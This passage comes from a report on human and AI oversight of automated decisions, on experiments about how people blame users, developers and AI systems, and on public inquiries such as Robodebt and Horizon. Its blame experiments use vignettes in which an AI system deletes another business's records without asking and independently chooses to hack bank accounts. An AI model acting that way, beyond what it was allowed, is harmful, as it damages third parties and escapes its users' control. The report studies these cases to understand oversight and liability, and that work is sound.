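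Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time and almost never discarded it, which Magesh and colleagues take as evidence against both blind trust and blanket distrust. That seems right for drafting questions, where a mistake mostly wastes time. But the researchers planted no errors and did not measure whether the eventual decisions were correct or how many claimants appealed. A summary that leaves out the claimant's account can lose her the benefit, and the omission is harder to notice than a clumsy question.

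### Explanations and wrong answers

Other experiments did plant errors. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates online and gave each of them eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with an AI's answer to each. Four answers were right and four wrong. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, so they had to judge the answer largely by what came with it. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Chance assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

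| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

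The last column is what the paper calls "false trust". Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments increase it, but by their own measure it was highest when people saw no explanation. Traces made people accept more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, and arguments on both sides lowered it by about seven. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The more reliable finding is that people accepted roughly half the wrong answers whatever they saw.

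Participants were poor judges of what helped them. When they found a trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were correct, compared with 67% when they found the trace unhelpful. They gave the highest ratings to the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards. A caseworker could therefore find a letter's reasons helpful for understanding a decision even if those reasons had not produced it, as in many of the faithfulness tests.

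*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it helps to show reviewers the case for each side. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They recorded a first guess, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's initial answer was right on three of each person's four, and told participants that it was usually but not always right.

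Anyone who had always agreed with that initial answer would have scored 75%. The group that read both arguments scored 73% and the other group 69%, and the planned tests found no overall benefit from the arguments. But when the model was wrong, the people who had read both sides were right more often. That comparison was exploratory, but these cases matter most to someone like the warehouse worker. The participants' success in them was partly luck, because in 20 of the 72 conversations where someone reached the right answer after a wrong initial one, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat.

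A second study in the same paper gave people far more time. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants read an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the model. They scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think people found support for some claim in the answer and let it raise their confidence in the conclusion. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without any AI also scored 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 people who had started from GPT-4's answers. The group was small, but its results suggest that starting from the model's answer can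 make a good researcher worse.

People may also check an assistant's work less carefully if it asks them questions first. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to judge an assistant's plans for everyday tasks such as buying a smart lock. Some plans broke a requirement shown on the same screen. The assistant first asked half the participants two questions about their preferences. This group spent an average of 55 seconds reading the plan, compared with 81 for the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty plans unchanged, compared with 39%. They also accepted more of the sound plans. Within this group, people accepted 60% of faulty plans when the error concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. If an agency's software asked a caseworker about the resignation before drafting the letter, the caseworker might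 then check that part of the letter less carefully.

### A second model as the reviewer

Because people read slowly, some organisations have one model check another's work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as reviewers. Each was shown a request for a restaurant that met several criteria, a set of customer reviews, and a recommendation that it had to accept or reject. Half the recommended restaurants failed one criterion, and the customer reviews always included one that revealed the problem. The researchers varied how much the recommendation said about the checks behind it, from nothing to a detailed account. When the recommendation was wrong, the detailed account falsely claimed that the failed criterion had been verified. The researchers also varied whether each customer review was labelled with its restaurant's name.

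Across 4,551 judgements, the reviewing models caught at least 99% of errors at every level of detail, but they rejected more correct work when it came with detailed accounts. When the customer reviews had no restaurant names, the models rejected 39% of correct recommendations that came without an account and 60% of those with the most detailed one. Chen and colleagues explain this with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell good work from bad and how much doubt it takes to make the reviewer reject work. The models' ability stayed about the same, but it took less doubt to make them reject work.

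The effect varied a lot between models. Qwen3-Next-80B's rate of rejecting correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose from 22% and 26% to 30% and 37%, increases too small to distinguish from chance. Adding restaurant names helped every model, and Qwen's false rejection rate with the most detailed account fell from 96% to 65%. Without the names, the most common reason the models gave for a false rejection was that they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Qwen's stated confidence was about 94 out of 100 whether it was wrongly rejecting or correctly accepting, so an agency could not have used that score to filter out its mistakes.

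At a benefits agency, such a reviewer would send many correct letters back to caseworkers. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half the work were faulty, detailed accounts would be worthwhile only where a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. A wrongly refused benefit might well be that harmful, but delayed letters also harm people. The near-perfect detection would probably not carry over to the warehouse worker's file, because each task had one clear error with the evidence in plain view, while her case depends on how to interpret some emails.

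Requiring a reviewing model to keep a fuller record does not reliably improve its reviews. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), two smaller models reviewed 288 proposed solutions to spatial tasks and, in one condition, also had to copy out the score of the alternative they recommended. With this requirement, one model found the best solution less often. The other found it more often but also broke the task's rules more often.

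If the second model decides which letters a person sees, it also shapes the human review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a different paper with a similar title, argues that oversight in public services depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent the reviewers are.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many government rules provide for human reviewers. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The EU's AI Act, still a proposal when Green wrote, also relies on human oversight.

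Green's first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice from software and override good advice. Judges in several American jurisdictions, for example, often overruled recommendations to release a defendant, and some treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and training reduces over-reliance without removing it. The task is also awkward because an agency buys software expecting it to outperform its staff, then asks the same staff to notice when the software is wrong.

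The second objection follows from the first, because requiring a safeguard that does not work makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can buy software that nobody would trust on its own, on the grounds that a person has the last word. Managers and suppliers can then praise the system when it does well and blame the operator when it doesn't. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green does not excuse the investigators, but thinks the people who chose the system were more responsible.

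Green proposes that before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency should have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of human review works, and get the public's approval of that justification.

Most of Green's evidence concerns risk scores and other predictive software from before language models, and it is mixed. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their system's errors, and Colorado's adjudicators improved on the model's drafts. The argument about blame rests on examples, which show that leaders can shift blame to a reviewer but not how often they do.

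Defenders of review usually reply that it fails when institutions design it badly. Green accepts that better design could help and mentions one promising method, having people make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion. The studies by Recchia and colleagues suggest that a quick guess is not enough, since their participants recorded one and still drifted towards wrong answers. A caseworker would probably have to read the file before making the preliminary decision, which takes the time the software was meant to save.

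Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, provide some of the best support for the reply. Their participants predicted people's incomes, or whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from a predictive model. Adding a language model's comments on every feature of the case did not significantly improve their decisions. The researchers then wrote a program that chose which comments to show, based on data about how earlier participants had reacted. It raised accuracy and reduced over-reliance with fewer comments. An agency that adopted this would let another program decide what the caseworker reads, and somebody would have to answer for that program as well.

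Who does the reviewing may matter as much as what they see. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that, among 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions in a randomised experiment, attitudes towards AI predicted success better than demographic factors did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes changes to the job, such as rotating reviewers between tasks, sharing long sessions among several people and dropping output targets that discourage scrutiny.

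The reply does little to defend the policies Green criticises. If the quality of review depends this much on its design, a rule that merely requires a human reviewer guarantees very little. An agency would need evidence about its own review arrangement, which is what Green asks for.

### What the experiments miss about caseload

None of these experiments put reviewers under the pressure that a benefits office does. Colorado's adjudicators worked on old claims with no backlog. The online participants judged a handful of answers for a small fee, and nobody lost money if they were wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who use AI agents said that under time pressure they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the output was produced. These are self-reports, so they don't measure how many errors get through.

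Errors are also much more common in experiments than they are likely to be in an office. Between a quarter and two thirds of the answers that participants saw in the studies above were wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of clinical summaries written by language models, in which 1.47% contained invented statements and 3.45% contained omissions. A reviewer who has just read 30 sound summaries has little reason to examine the next one closely. Professional training is not a complete protection either. The same paper describes an American case in which neither the lawyer who filed the citations nor the trial judge noticed that the cited court decisions did not exist.

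Short trials can also miss changes over time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a paper based on workshops with domain experts, notes that people in real jobs oversee AI for longer and over repeated sessions, which may reveal additional problems. The Colorado trial was planned to last five weeks and ran only a few weeks longer. Over a longer trial, its adjudicators might have edited less as they came to trust the drafts, or edited faster with practice.

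A heavy caseload could have moved the Colorado results in either direction. The tool might have helped more, because tired adjudicators write worse questions, or it might have led them to send more drafts unread. To find out, an agency could vary the number of claims reviewers handle per day and count the planted errors they catch. It would have to stop any faulty letters they approved from reaching claimants.

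## Experiments on whom people blame

If the reviewer misses the mistake and the wrong letter goes out, somebody, perhaps a manager, a journalist or a jury, will eventually ask whose fault it was. Researchers have run experiments on how people assign blame when an AI system could be at fault. In some of them people mostly blame the AI, and in others they shift blame onto the person working beside it.

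### The path model of blame

Several of these studies draw on a psychological model from Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*. It treats blame as a judgement that people reach by settling a series of questions:

1. Did something happen that broke a norm?
2. Did an agent, meaning a person or a group, cause it? If not, people may be angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame.
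3. Did the agent do it on purpose?
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons? Good reasons reduce the blame.
5. If not, should the agent have prevented it (obligation), and could the agent have prevented it (capacity)?

In the warehouse worker's case, the caseworker helped cause the refusal but presumably did not mean to refuse a valid claim, so blame depends on the last question. The caseworker had a duty to check the file, but two minutes per letter was probably not enough time to do so.

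Malle and colleagues also argue that blame needs a warrant. Someone can be angry without giving a reason, but anyone who publicly blames a person must be able to give one, such as that the person could have prevented the harm. A claimant who cannot find out how the agency reached its decision therefore has good cause to be angry but little to support an accusation against any particular person.

### Mock jurors and four possible culprits

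An AI system cannot be a defendant, so court records cannot show how much blame jurors would have given it, or who received that blame instead. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in an experiment with 199 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

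The participants first learned a simplified version of the negligence test, covering carelessness, causation and foreseeable harm. Each participant then judged two of four stories, all involving a loss of $100,000:

- *Fake kidnapping.* A fan clones an influencer's voice, using an AI tool for one recording and ordinary software for the rest. A scammer plays one of the recordings to her husband, who pays a ransom without ringing her.
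- *Weight-loss plan.* A man passes on an AI system's diet to a friend, along with its warning about kidney conditions, and adds his own advice to fast. The friend has a kidney condition, ignores the warning and ends up in hospital.
- *Leaked manuscript.* An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system. The company trains the system on it, other users extract long passages, and the publisher cancels the book deal.
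- *Data loss.* A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share.

In every story the victim sues both the user and the company behind the AI. The paper calls this company the deployer, but it also developed the system. The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system.
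2. They learned that the AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law converts fault into money, and divided it once more while a calculator showed the resulting payments.

In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI system some fault in at least one story, and about a quarter of all judgements gave it some. The share was nearly 40% for the leaked manuscript and the data loss, but only 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet, where the researchers had removed the company's system from the chain of causes. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data because it acted "without checking with anyone first". Another reasoned that the system could delete files only if the company's settings let it. People who attributed more of a mind to the AI systems they use every day were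 hardly more inclined to blame the AI in the stories.

The path model predicted the order of blame fairly well, but it was a poor guide to the percentages that a court needs. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether each party caused the harm, intended it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When two parties were both judged to have caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more yes answers to the last two questions received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But two parties with identical answers received shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time.

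### Where the AI's share went

Three participants initially assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, one gave the AI's whole share to the company and another scaled up the other three shares in proportion. The third raised the author to 25% and the editor to 45% and cut the company to 30%, although nobody's conduct had changed.

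Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" for cases where some of the AI's share of the blame ends up with the victim or the user. How often this happened depends on the benchmark. If the company should have absorbed the AI's whole share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23, and both in 17. If it counts as neutral for everyone else's share to grow in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgements (27%).

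The higher figure assumes that a company should answer for everything its system does wrong. There is a precedent in how courts treat employers. A Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19% of the fault to the employer's own 45%, which took the employer past the state's 60% threshold for paying the whole award. But an AI system is not an employee, and a juror who scales up everyone's share of the blame is not singling out the victim. The 27% is better evidence that people move blame onto victims and users, but it represents only 26 judgements, about 7% of those in the study. Some of the movement may also come from people simply changing their minds, because no comparison group reconsidered its answers with the AI still on the list.

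Some psychologists would not be surprised that people sometimes move blame onto a victim without new evidence. *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* (Niemi and Young, 2014), a reply to the path model, raised victim blaming as a possible exception to standard models of blame.

### How the same percentages become different payments

American states use different rules to decide who pays, and how much, based on fault. Under *comparative negligence*, the court deducts the victim's share of the fault from the award. Under *contributory negligence*, a victim with any fault receives nothing. Under *proportionate liability*, each defendant pays only for its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect everything owed from any defendant at fault, even one with a 1% share. Many states set a threshold between these rules, such as denying damages to victims who bear at least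 half of the fault, or making a defendant pay for everyone only if it bears at least 51%.

The choice matters most when one defendant cannot pay. If the editor has no money, the three participants' second answers would give the author these amounts out of the $100,000 loss:

| Rules | Company 55%, author 10% | Company 47%, author 12% | Company 30%, author 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, proportionate liability | $55,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
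| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability from 51% | $90,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| Contributory negligence, with either rule for defendants | $0 | $0 | $0 |

All three participants agreed on everyone's share of the fault until they learned that the AI could not be assigned any. Under the 51% threshold, the participant who scaled up the other shares would leave the author $43,000 worse off than the one who gave the AI's share to the company.

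In the third phase, some participants learned a rule with such a threshold and others learned only the gradual rules. Nguyen and colleagues expected people to adjust their findings of fault so that the victim would be paid, but only 10 of 258 judgements crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had not heard of one. Across all the threshold rules, learning the rule raised the share of verdicts on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but no single rule had a clear effect.

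The few people who crossed a threshold never mentioned the money. One raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, citing an assurance about data safety that was not in the story. Another lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and repeated the earlier reasons almost word for word. Like the reasoning traces that omitted a hint, human explanations may leave out what influenced a decision.

### The proposal for joint liability

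Nguyen and colleagues propose an exception for harm involving generative AI. If two or more parties deployed or used such a system without reasonable care and unintentionally caused a single harm, the victim could collect the whole award from any of them. Nevada and Oregon generally limit defendants to their own shares but already keep joint liability for some environmental harms. The idea is that AI companies usually have more money than their users, so victims would no longer lose compensation when blame shifts to a user.

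The proposal does not help victims when the leaked blame falls on them, as happened in 24% of the judgements that had blamed the AI. The paper accepts that the proposal could also burden small companies. Its claim that jurors would not invent fault to reach a rich defendant seems less secure than the rest, because the data are compatible with a modest effect. The paper also cites a 2012 study of real verdicts by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states that bar victims with at least 51% from recovering damages. That study could not establish that the rule caused the difference, but it suggests that real juries may pay more attention to thresholds than these participants did.

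The proposal would probably help less with institutional decisions, because a benefits agency or a large employer can normally pay damages. A bigger worry is that a jury that could not blame the agent might assign a share of the blame to the affected person, for example by deciding that the warehouse worker should have written a clearer statement.

### Sharing responsibility with an AI colleague

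Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the caseworker's in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In four experiments with 1,801 people in total, participants read about a two-member team that processes loans at a bank, made up of either two employees or one employee and an AI system. The bank then found the team responsible for a mistake, without saying which member had made it. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100. The scores below are the share given to the first member, who was always human and in some versions was the participant.

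| Mistake | Who the first employee was | Share when the teammate was human | Share when the teammate was an AI | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (302 people) | The participant | 40.8 | 47.8 | 0.24 |
| Falsified client finances (602 people, including the next row) | Someone else | 51.4 | 64.6 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 | 0.60 |
| Loans that clients could not repay (296 people) | The participant | 48.5 | 58.9 | 0.52 |
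| Discrimination (601 people, including the next row) | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 | 0.40 |
| Discrimination | The participant | 45.3 | 55.6 | 0.46 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The human's share of the responsibility rose by 7 to 13 points in every comparison, even when participants had to assign it to themselves.

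Nyilasy and colleagues think the cause is perceived autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits that others have set, so they assume the person had the real discretion. In the experiment with 602 people, ratings of autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect. Neither beliefs about the AI's mental abilities nor feeling threatened by the AI explained it.

The researchers did not preregister these experiments, but the consistent results make a chance finding unlikely. Their interpretation is more debatable. They regard an even split as the right answer because the story gave no reason to blame either member more, which assumes that an AI system can carry half of the responsibility. Someone who thinks software cannot be responsible at all would say that participants blamed the human too little. In the first experiment, participants gave the AI slightly more than half. The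 results are therefore consistent with Elish's moral crumple zone, but they don't establish that operators take more blame than their control justifies. Participants also could not use the slider to blame the bank, the manager who set the workload or the company that sold the system.

### Adding the developer to the story

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, did include another party in the story. Participants from the UK and the US read about a man who uses a popular AI system that hacks into bank accounts. They rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

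Blame depended heavily on whether the man had explicitly asked for the crime. When he told the AI to hack the bank, the 54 people who read that version gave him 87 for blame and the AI 47. When he asked it only to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided on its own to hack the bank, 56 other people gave him 50 and the AI 74. Another experiment reversed the roles, so the AI made the vague request and the man decided to hack. He scored 94, about 20 points more than the AI had for the same choice. This fits the idea that people blame humans more than machines because they see humans as freer.

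New groups then read versions in which the developer had also behaved badly. In the version where the AI chose the crime, the developer had not tested the AI properly. The 78 participants who read this version gave the developer a blame score of 82, the AI 68 and the man 36. The man's score was 13 points lower than without the developer (p = .044, d ≈ 0.4). In the version where the man ordered the hack, the developer had released the system knowing that it could suggest attacks on banks, but the man's score barely changed.

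The drop is not strong evidence, because it comes from comparing two separate studies whose stories also differed in other ways. In the version with the developer, for example, the man also went shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which one would expect to raise his blame. The AI's score fell too, by about five points, and there was no reliable difference between the two falls. So the developer's presence may have lowered blame generally, not just for the user.

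In another version, Carro and Lagnado left the developer out and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The man's blame fell further, to 28. Participants may hold each contributor less responsible when more contributors are listed, even if the added ones are only parts of the same machine. A lawyer defending an agency would then have a reason to describe the integrator, the model and each software tool in detail.

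### Why the results differ

The bank loan and bank hacking studies seem to contradict each other because they make different comparisons. In the loan study, Nyilasy and colleagues found that an employee got more blame when working with an AI than with a person. In the hacking study, Carro and Lagnado compared the AI with its user within the same story, and the AI usually got more blame. Their readers knew that the AI had chosen the crime. The loan stories left open who had erred, and participants seem to have relied on assumptions about who was in charge.

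The answer format also matters. Percentages have to add up to 100, so when Nguyen and colleagues removed the AI, somebody had to receive its share. People rating each party separately could blame everyone or nobody. People who can answer more freely may not choose a single culprit. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people manipulative chatbot replies. The participants variously held the companies, the model and the users responsible, and often described responsibility as shared or ambiguous, an ambiguity that a juror filling in percentages cannot express.

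People also judge moral blame differently from legal fault. The mock jurors, who had just learned a legal test, assigned the AI no fault in three quarters of their judgements. Participants in the hacking study had no such training, and gave the AI a blame score above 70 out of 100 when it chose the crime. The two studies used different stories too, so the training probably explains only part of the gap.

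This suggests that in the warehouse worker's case, internal reviewers would probably blame the caseworker more if they considered only the caseworker and the software than if they also considered the manager who set the pace and the company that wrote the prompt.

### What short stories leave out

The stories present the facts as settled. Participants in the mock-juror study read one line on each point, for example that the company could easily have made its system ask before deleting files. In a dispute over a refusal letter, the parties would argue about points like these, and the company might hold most of the evidence.

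The participants also decided alone. Real jurors have to defend their percentages to one another, which might expose a weak reason for blaming the victim or persuade others to accept it. *Diverging Decisions* had 220 mock jurors deliberate in 49 juries, but none of these experiments included deliberation. Written stories may also exaggerate victim blaming. According to *Intimate partner rape*, a study of mock jurors, some research has found that people blame the victim less when they watch the case on video than when they read it. The mock jurors in the AI study were also unusual in that all had a university degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it.

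Often no jury decides who is liable. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, start from American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation. They point out that court-appointed experts determine liability in some legal systems, and that earlier research had not established whether the same pattern holds there. A specialist tribunal decides unemployment appeals, so these may resemble those systems more than American jury trials. If the pattern extends to benefits, a caseworker would be safer approving the agent's draft than overruling it, which is a bad incentive for someone whose job is to catch the agent's mistakes.

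Managers are even harder to study this way. A manager deciding whether to discipline a caseworker knows the person and the backlog, and may have chosen the software, in which case blaming the caseworker could be a way to avoid blame. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people say about responsibility, not what they do, such as reporting an error or accepting a penalty.

The experiments offer even less evidence about voters. None of the stories involved a public agency, a minister or a mistake that affected thousands of people, so the results do not show whether the public would blame a government, its supplier or its staff for many wrong refusals.

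## Public inquiries into earlier automated decisions

Four automated systems each wronged thousands of people, and enough years have passed to see who answered for them. None used a language model. Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the British Post Office's Horizon system all led to public inquiries. Michigan never held one into its MiDAS fraud-detection software, so the evidence there comes from lawsuits and the state's own review.

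### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services used to compare the income that benefit recipients declared with what their employers had told the tax office. If the two differed, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and sometimes asked the employer for pay records. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year. The overview by the Royal Commission into the scheme, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, describes how the department replaced most of this work from 2015, with 866,857 possible overpayments to pursue:

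1. The system compared the two income figures and told the recipient to go online and explain any difference.
2. If the recipient did not reply or could not explain it, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period.
3. For any fortnight in which this average exceeded the income limit, the system assumed an overpayment and raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. That averages A$1,000 across the year's 26 fortnights, so the system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while she claimed. But the law based her entitlement on what she actually earned each fortnight.

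Someone who received a debt notice would have found it hard to object. The scheme went back about five years, but the department's website told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters, and the debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, for which the department was responsible. The proposal sent to Cabinet did not mention averaging. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials gave him an untrue explanation of the 2014 advice, and ministers then cited his favourable report as proof that the scheme was legal.

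Appeals did not stop it either. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeal tribunal, ruled that the averaging was unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department corrected the individual cases it lost but otherwise ignored the rulings, which the tribunal did not publish. This resembles the accountability sink that Davies describes, except that the department had heard the complaint and could have changed the system.

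Two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings. The second led to a declaration that November that averaged income could not establish a debt. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.75 billion.

The court approved a further A$475 million in robodebt compensation on 23 June 2026. That averages about A$3,800 for each of the roughly 125,000 registered claimants reported in Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments will be made between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first payments to people who chose an individual assessment will be made in mid-2028.

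The consequences for officials were lighter. The Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 people had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It named two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, but could not punish them because they had left. The four serving officials received penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions, according to the commission's *Executive summary*.

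The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) then found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission referred neither to prosecutors, because key admissions it had obtained were inadmissible in criminal courts. It cleared the other four people, including Scott Morrison, who had authorised the proposal's development as a minister before becoming prime minister. The hearings were private (Monash Lens, *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*).

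### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model took into account whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. An official reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show what had produced the score.

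The software was only part of the problem. A fraud team also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used a childminding agency it suspected. Parents who could not prove they had paid their own small share of the costs had to repay the entire year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court, the Council of State, upheld this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

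In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families. That year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, told managers that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but they did not follow her advice. Journalists and two members of parliament continued to pursue the case, and a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in November 2020. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), criticised the government, parliament and the courts.

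The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before an election that returned Mark Rutte as prime minister. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection regulator later fined the authority €2.75 million and €3.7 million, but the money stayed within the state. Each parent the state recognises as a victim receives at least €30,000. Palmen later became the state secretary in charge of the compensation.

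### MiDAS in Michigan

MiDAS is the closest of the four to the warehouse worker's case. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced it in October 2013 to find fraudulent claims. When a claimant's information conflicted with the employer's, the system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used. Claimants who did not answer within ten days could receive a finding of fraud without any staff looking at the case. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, and the agency could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

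Claimants sued in federal court in 2015. The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone that year and later rechecked its cases. Of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The two rates aren't directly comparable because staff may have handled different kinds of cases, but nearly 10,000 people were wrongly accused even with staff involved.

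Compensation depended on a separate class action against the state. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state settled for $20 million. Claimants also sued three of the contractors and several officials in federal court. In 2019, a federal appeals court refused to give the officials immunity at that stage.

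### Horizon and the Post Office

Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied for post office branches from 1999, calculated how much money each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running it, responsible for the difference. Many subpostmasters made up the shortfalls from their savings. The Post Office, not Horizon, decided whether to accuse someone of theft. It could also bring its own prosecutions, so it investigated the losses it claimed to have suffered.

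About 1,000 people were convicted in the Post Office scandal, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. In July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge chairing the public inquiry, reported a "real possibility" that 13 suicides were connected to the scandal. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that the inquiry found that Fujitsu employees knew the system had bugs and that Post Office officials should have known it was faulty.

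Alan Bates, a subpostmaster in Wales, first complained of unexplained shortfalls in 2000. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* recounts that the press took up the story in 2009. Bates and 554 others then sued the Post Office as a group. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. It relied heavily on Fujitsu's error records, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing. The claimants settled for £58 million, but most of it went on legal costs.

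Parliament quashed Post Office convictions by statute in 2024, after a television drama made the case famous. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) puts the number of quashed convictions at 611. It reports that three compensation schemes had paid about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026, and that 2,434 people had not received full redress. Fixed-sum offers took 143 days on average, against a target of 30. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, blames the slow, adversarial process largely on the Post Office itself and not just its lawyers. Fujitsu has admitted a "moral obligation" to contribute but had paid nothing when The Justice Gap's article appeared.

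Criminal responsibility for the Post Office scandal is still unsettled. According to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*, police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028. They warned that a lack of staff could delay this by up to five years. The inquiry's fuller report was still to come at the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Top 10 Post Office scandal stories of 2025* (2025).

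### The presumption that a computer was working

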